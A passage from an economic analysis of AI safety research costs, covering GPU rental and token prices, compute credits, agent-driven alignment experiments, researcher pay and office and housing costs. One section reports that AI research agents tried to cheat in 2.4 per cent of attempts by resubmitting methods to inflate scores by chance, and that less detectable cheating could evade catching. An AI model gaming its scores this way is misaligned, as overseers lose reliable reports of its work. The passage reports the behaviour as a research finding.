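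Small buyers may also pay more because they can't commit for long. Renting 64 H100s for a year would have cost $953,000 at the October 2025 midpoint and $1.35 million at the April 2026 midpoint. Providers typically want a quarter of the total in advance, or about $336,000 at the April price. A nonprofit with a six-month grant can't easily sign such a contract, but a large funder could rent the chips and share them among its grantees. The saving depends on how much the grantees use the chips. If they used them only half the time, each hour of use would cost $4.80 per chip at the April price, more than Nebius now charges on demand.

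### Cheaper answers and dearer tests

The price of a model's output has moved very differently from the rent of a chip. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and worked out what it cost to run each model on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Their main calculation has the form

log(cost of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time

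with the score on a scale that allows for the limit of 100 per cent. β₂ shows how the cost of a fixed score changes each year. They found that it fell by a factor of five to ten, which means β₂ was between about −1.6 and −2.3 in natural logs. A result that cost $100 one year would cost $10 to $20 the next.

These price drops apply to the best bargains, because Gundlach and colleagues used the lowest price on offer and left out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. When they included all models, prices fell much more slowly. They attribute a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition.

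*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured the wider market instead and found a much smaller fall. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with 4,605 test scores to estimate how the price per token changed for models of the same ability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, it fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 10 to 59 per cent. The true fall may be smaller, because some of the tests showed signs that their questions had leaked into models' training data.

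Zhu found that prices did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that token prices had dropped by nearly 60 per cent since May. Zhu's data end in July, so both could be right, although an average price can also fall because customers switch to cheaper models.

Almost all the savings in Zhu's data came from new models. The price of any one model fell by only about 7 per cent a year. A researcher who has to repeat an experiment on the same model therefore saves little, while a researcher who only needs help sorting documents or writing code can switch to a cheaper model.

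An organisation that tests the newest models faces rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models became larger and wrote much longer chains of reasoning. At that rate, a $10,000 evaluation would cost $30,000 to $180,000 a year later. In an extreme case they cite, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model on a set of visual puzzles.

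A test can cost more even when the price per token falls. If the price falls by 40 per cent and the test uses five times as many tokens, it costs three times as much (0.6 × 5 = 3). Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen at constant quality, although the data on tasks covered few models. METR has to examine new models as they appear, so its compute budget could buy fewer tests even in a year when every published token price falls. A group that studies small, openly available models can avoid most of this increase.

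### Credits and public machines

Some researchers don't pay the market price for compute. AI companies have given outside researchers free credits for their models, and governments give researchers time on public machines such as Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. This support can hide a rise in costs, because an organisation's accounts may leave out compute that somebody else paid for.

A compute credit in dollars buys less when prices rise. When Nebius raised the price of an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour, the time a $10,000 credit could buy fell by 14 per cent, from 2,597 hours to 2,222. A grant of a fixed number of chip-hours would have kept its value.

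Credits may also become scarcer when researchers need them most. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and saying that demand has historically exceeded capacity. When demand exceeds capacity, giving compute away leaves a lab with less to sell or use for its own research. Evaluators also have to decide whether free credits from a company could make them less independent of it.

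Researchers usually have to apply and wait to use public machines. If three researchers on $200,000 each have nothing useful to do for a month, their salaries cost the organisation $50,000, enough to rent one of Nvidia's H200 chips for more than 11,000 hours at $4.50 an hour. Waiting for a free machine can therefore cost a small team in a hurry more than renting one, though most researchers could find other work to do while they waited.

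### The compute bill of a small experiment

For many projects, compute is cheap compared with people. For example, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour by AI models, such as deception and flattering users by agreeing with them. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeatedly training a small model in different ways. Each attempt took about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, and each agent cost roughly $4 an hour in fees for the model it ran on.

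If the agents make 150 attempts, about the number that Chen and colleagues scored for each problem, the training takes 75 chip-hours. But an organisation that keeps five H200s for the full 48 hours pays for 240 chip-hours, because it also pays while the agents read and plan. The next table shows the bill at Nebius' prices before and after the October increase.

| Cost | H200 at $4.50 an hour | H200 at $5.40 an hour |
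|---|---|---|
| Five chips for 48 hours | $1,080 | $1,296 |
| Fees for five agents | $960 | $960 |
| One researcher for 40 hours at $150 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $8,040 | $8,256 |

A 20 per cent rise in the chip price adds less than 3 per cent to the total. If the organisation paid only for the 75 hours of training, the chips would cost $338 at the old price and $405 at the new one. This leaves out the cost of testing each trained model. The models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and chips would make up much more of the bill in an experiment with a model ten times larger.

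### Can compute replace scarce researchers?

An agent costs $4 an hour and a person costs $150, so organisations have a strong reason to buy compute instead of hiring. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, tested how well agents running on the company's Claude Opus 4.8 could do the work. The agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, ran it and shared the results with one another.

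For each problem, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five public tests. They never saw the test questions, and a separate program rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Another test, which the agents didn't know about, checked whether the improvement carried over to new questions.

It did for all ten problems, and the chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Running five agents for that long cost about $128 in fees, compared with up to $1,200 for a human idea.

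That comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each failed attempt, while the people had to submit their ideas without testing them. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so some of its lead may be luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest, and they note that their volunteers may have been weaker than the strongest researchers at frontier labs.

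More surprisingly, the agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a person's idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. For this kind of problem, suggesting what to try may no longer be a scarce skill.

Chen and colleagues also tried a more realistic task. They gave agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's usual safety training. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the agents raised its score on an automated test of all ten problems to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The test covers only those ten problems, so it doesn't show that the model was nearly as safe overall.

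All of these problems had a score that the agents could try to raise, because people had already decided which behaviours mattered and built tests for them. Much safety research, such as checking whether a model has dangerous aims that nobody has thought to look for, has no test like this. The agents also tried to cheat in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. The researchers caught these cases, but agents that tried harder to avoid detection could be more difficult to catch.

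### What would agents do to pay?

If AI agents can do part of the work, a donor can expand a project without pushing up pay as much. In the earlier example, with a supply elasticity of 0.5, doubling spending on staff raised pay by 59 per cent and labour by 26 per cent. If the field starts with $100 million of spending on staff and puts $50 million of the new $100 million into agents and chips instead, pay rises by 31 per cent, and the field gets 14 per cent more labour plus whatever the agents produce.

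At $4 an hour for each agent and $5.40 an hour for its chip, the other $50 million would buy about 5.3 million hours of agent work. But somebody has to decide what the agents should do and whether to believe the results. If every ten agent-hours needed one hour of an experienced researcher's attention, this would occupy about 270 researchers full time for a year. Chen and colleagues had their agents write a short paper about every method because no person could have checked them all by rerunning them.

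Agents would therefore probably hold down pay for people who run well-defined experiments and raise it for people who choose problems and judge results. In the earlier example, research leads' pay rises by 37 per cent when the field doubles its spending on them. If agents made leads so useful that the field tripled its spending on them, their pay would rise by 69 per cent. Pay also depends on how the labs respond. If agents let labs employ fewer ordinary researchers, some of those researchers might accept lower pay at a nonprofit, but labs may spend the savings on higher offers to the best researchers.

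An organisation that relies on agents is also more exposed to the price of compute. If half of its budget goes on compute, a 41 per cent rise in that price adds more than 20 per cent to its costs. A lab could also raise the price of the model behind the agents or stop selling it to outsiders.

### Offices and the people in them

Office rent usually matters much less than pay or compute. For illustration, a nonprofit that rents 150 square feet per person at $60 a square foot per year would spend $9,000 a year on each desk. If an employee earns $200,000 and the employer pays another 30 per cent in taxes and benefits, even a 50 per cent rise in rent would add less than 2 per cent to the cost of employing them.

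More safety funding would hardly affect a city's rents. At 150 square feet each, 500 new researchers would need 75,000 square feet, while San Francisco has tens of millions of square feet of offices. AI companies can affect rents more, because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered there and lease large buildings. As with chips, the price safety organisations pay depends mostly on demand from other customers, including the labs.

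Office space near other safety researchers is harder to find than office space elsewhere in the same city. Constellation, Lighthaven and FAR.Labs in Berkeley, and the London Initiative for Safe AI, bring together people from different organisations, which can help them find colleagues and hear about results early. An empty office a few miles away doesn't offer that, even if the rent is low. If donors paid for many more researchers in Berkeley in a single year, the Berkeley spaces could fill up while the city still had plenty of vacant offices.

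That shortage might never appear in a rent index, because a workspace that depends on donations may choose members by the quality of their work instead of charging as much as it can. When it fills up, the price stays the same and the waiting list grows. A funder who wants to know whether a lack of space is limiting the field should check the waiting list as well as the cost of a desk, and should count any subsidy, since a free desk worth $9,000 is part of the research's cost.

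Leasing and furnishing new shared space takes time but doesn't require rare skills. Persuading enough good researchers to move in together is harder. A group of organisations that moved at the same time could fill a new space without bidding up the price of desks in existing buildings.

Location affects budgets much more through housing than through office rent. Suppose a researcher rents a flat for $3,000 a month and the rent rises by 20 per cent. They would pay an extra $7,200 a year. If they keep 65 per cent of any raise after tax, they would need about $11,000 more in salary to cover it. The same 20 per cent rise in office rent would cost their employer $1,800 a year. As an indication of what employers will pay for location, Timaeus offers a 25 per cent bonus for working from one of its hubs. At the top of its salary range, the bonus is worth $40,000, more than four times the $9,000 annual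 cost of the researcher's desk.

Several thousand Anthropic employees will be able to sell shares by mid-2027, and some will probably use the money to buy homes around San Francisco. If that pushes up housing costs, local nonprofits will have to raise pay to keep their staff, even if they receive no new donations. An organisation that hires people elsewhere can avoid much of this cost, but its staff will see less of the researchers in Berkeley.
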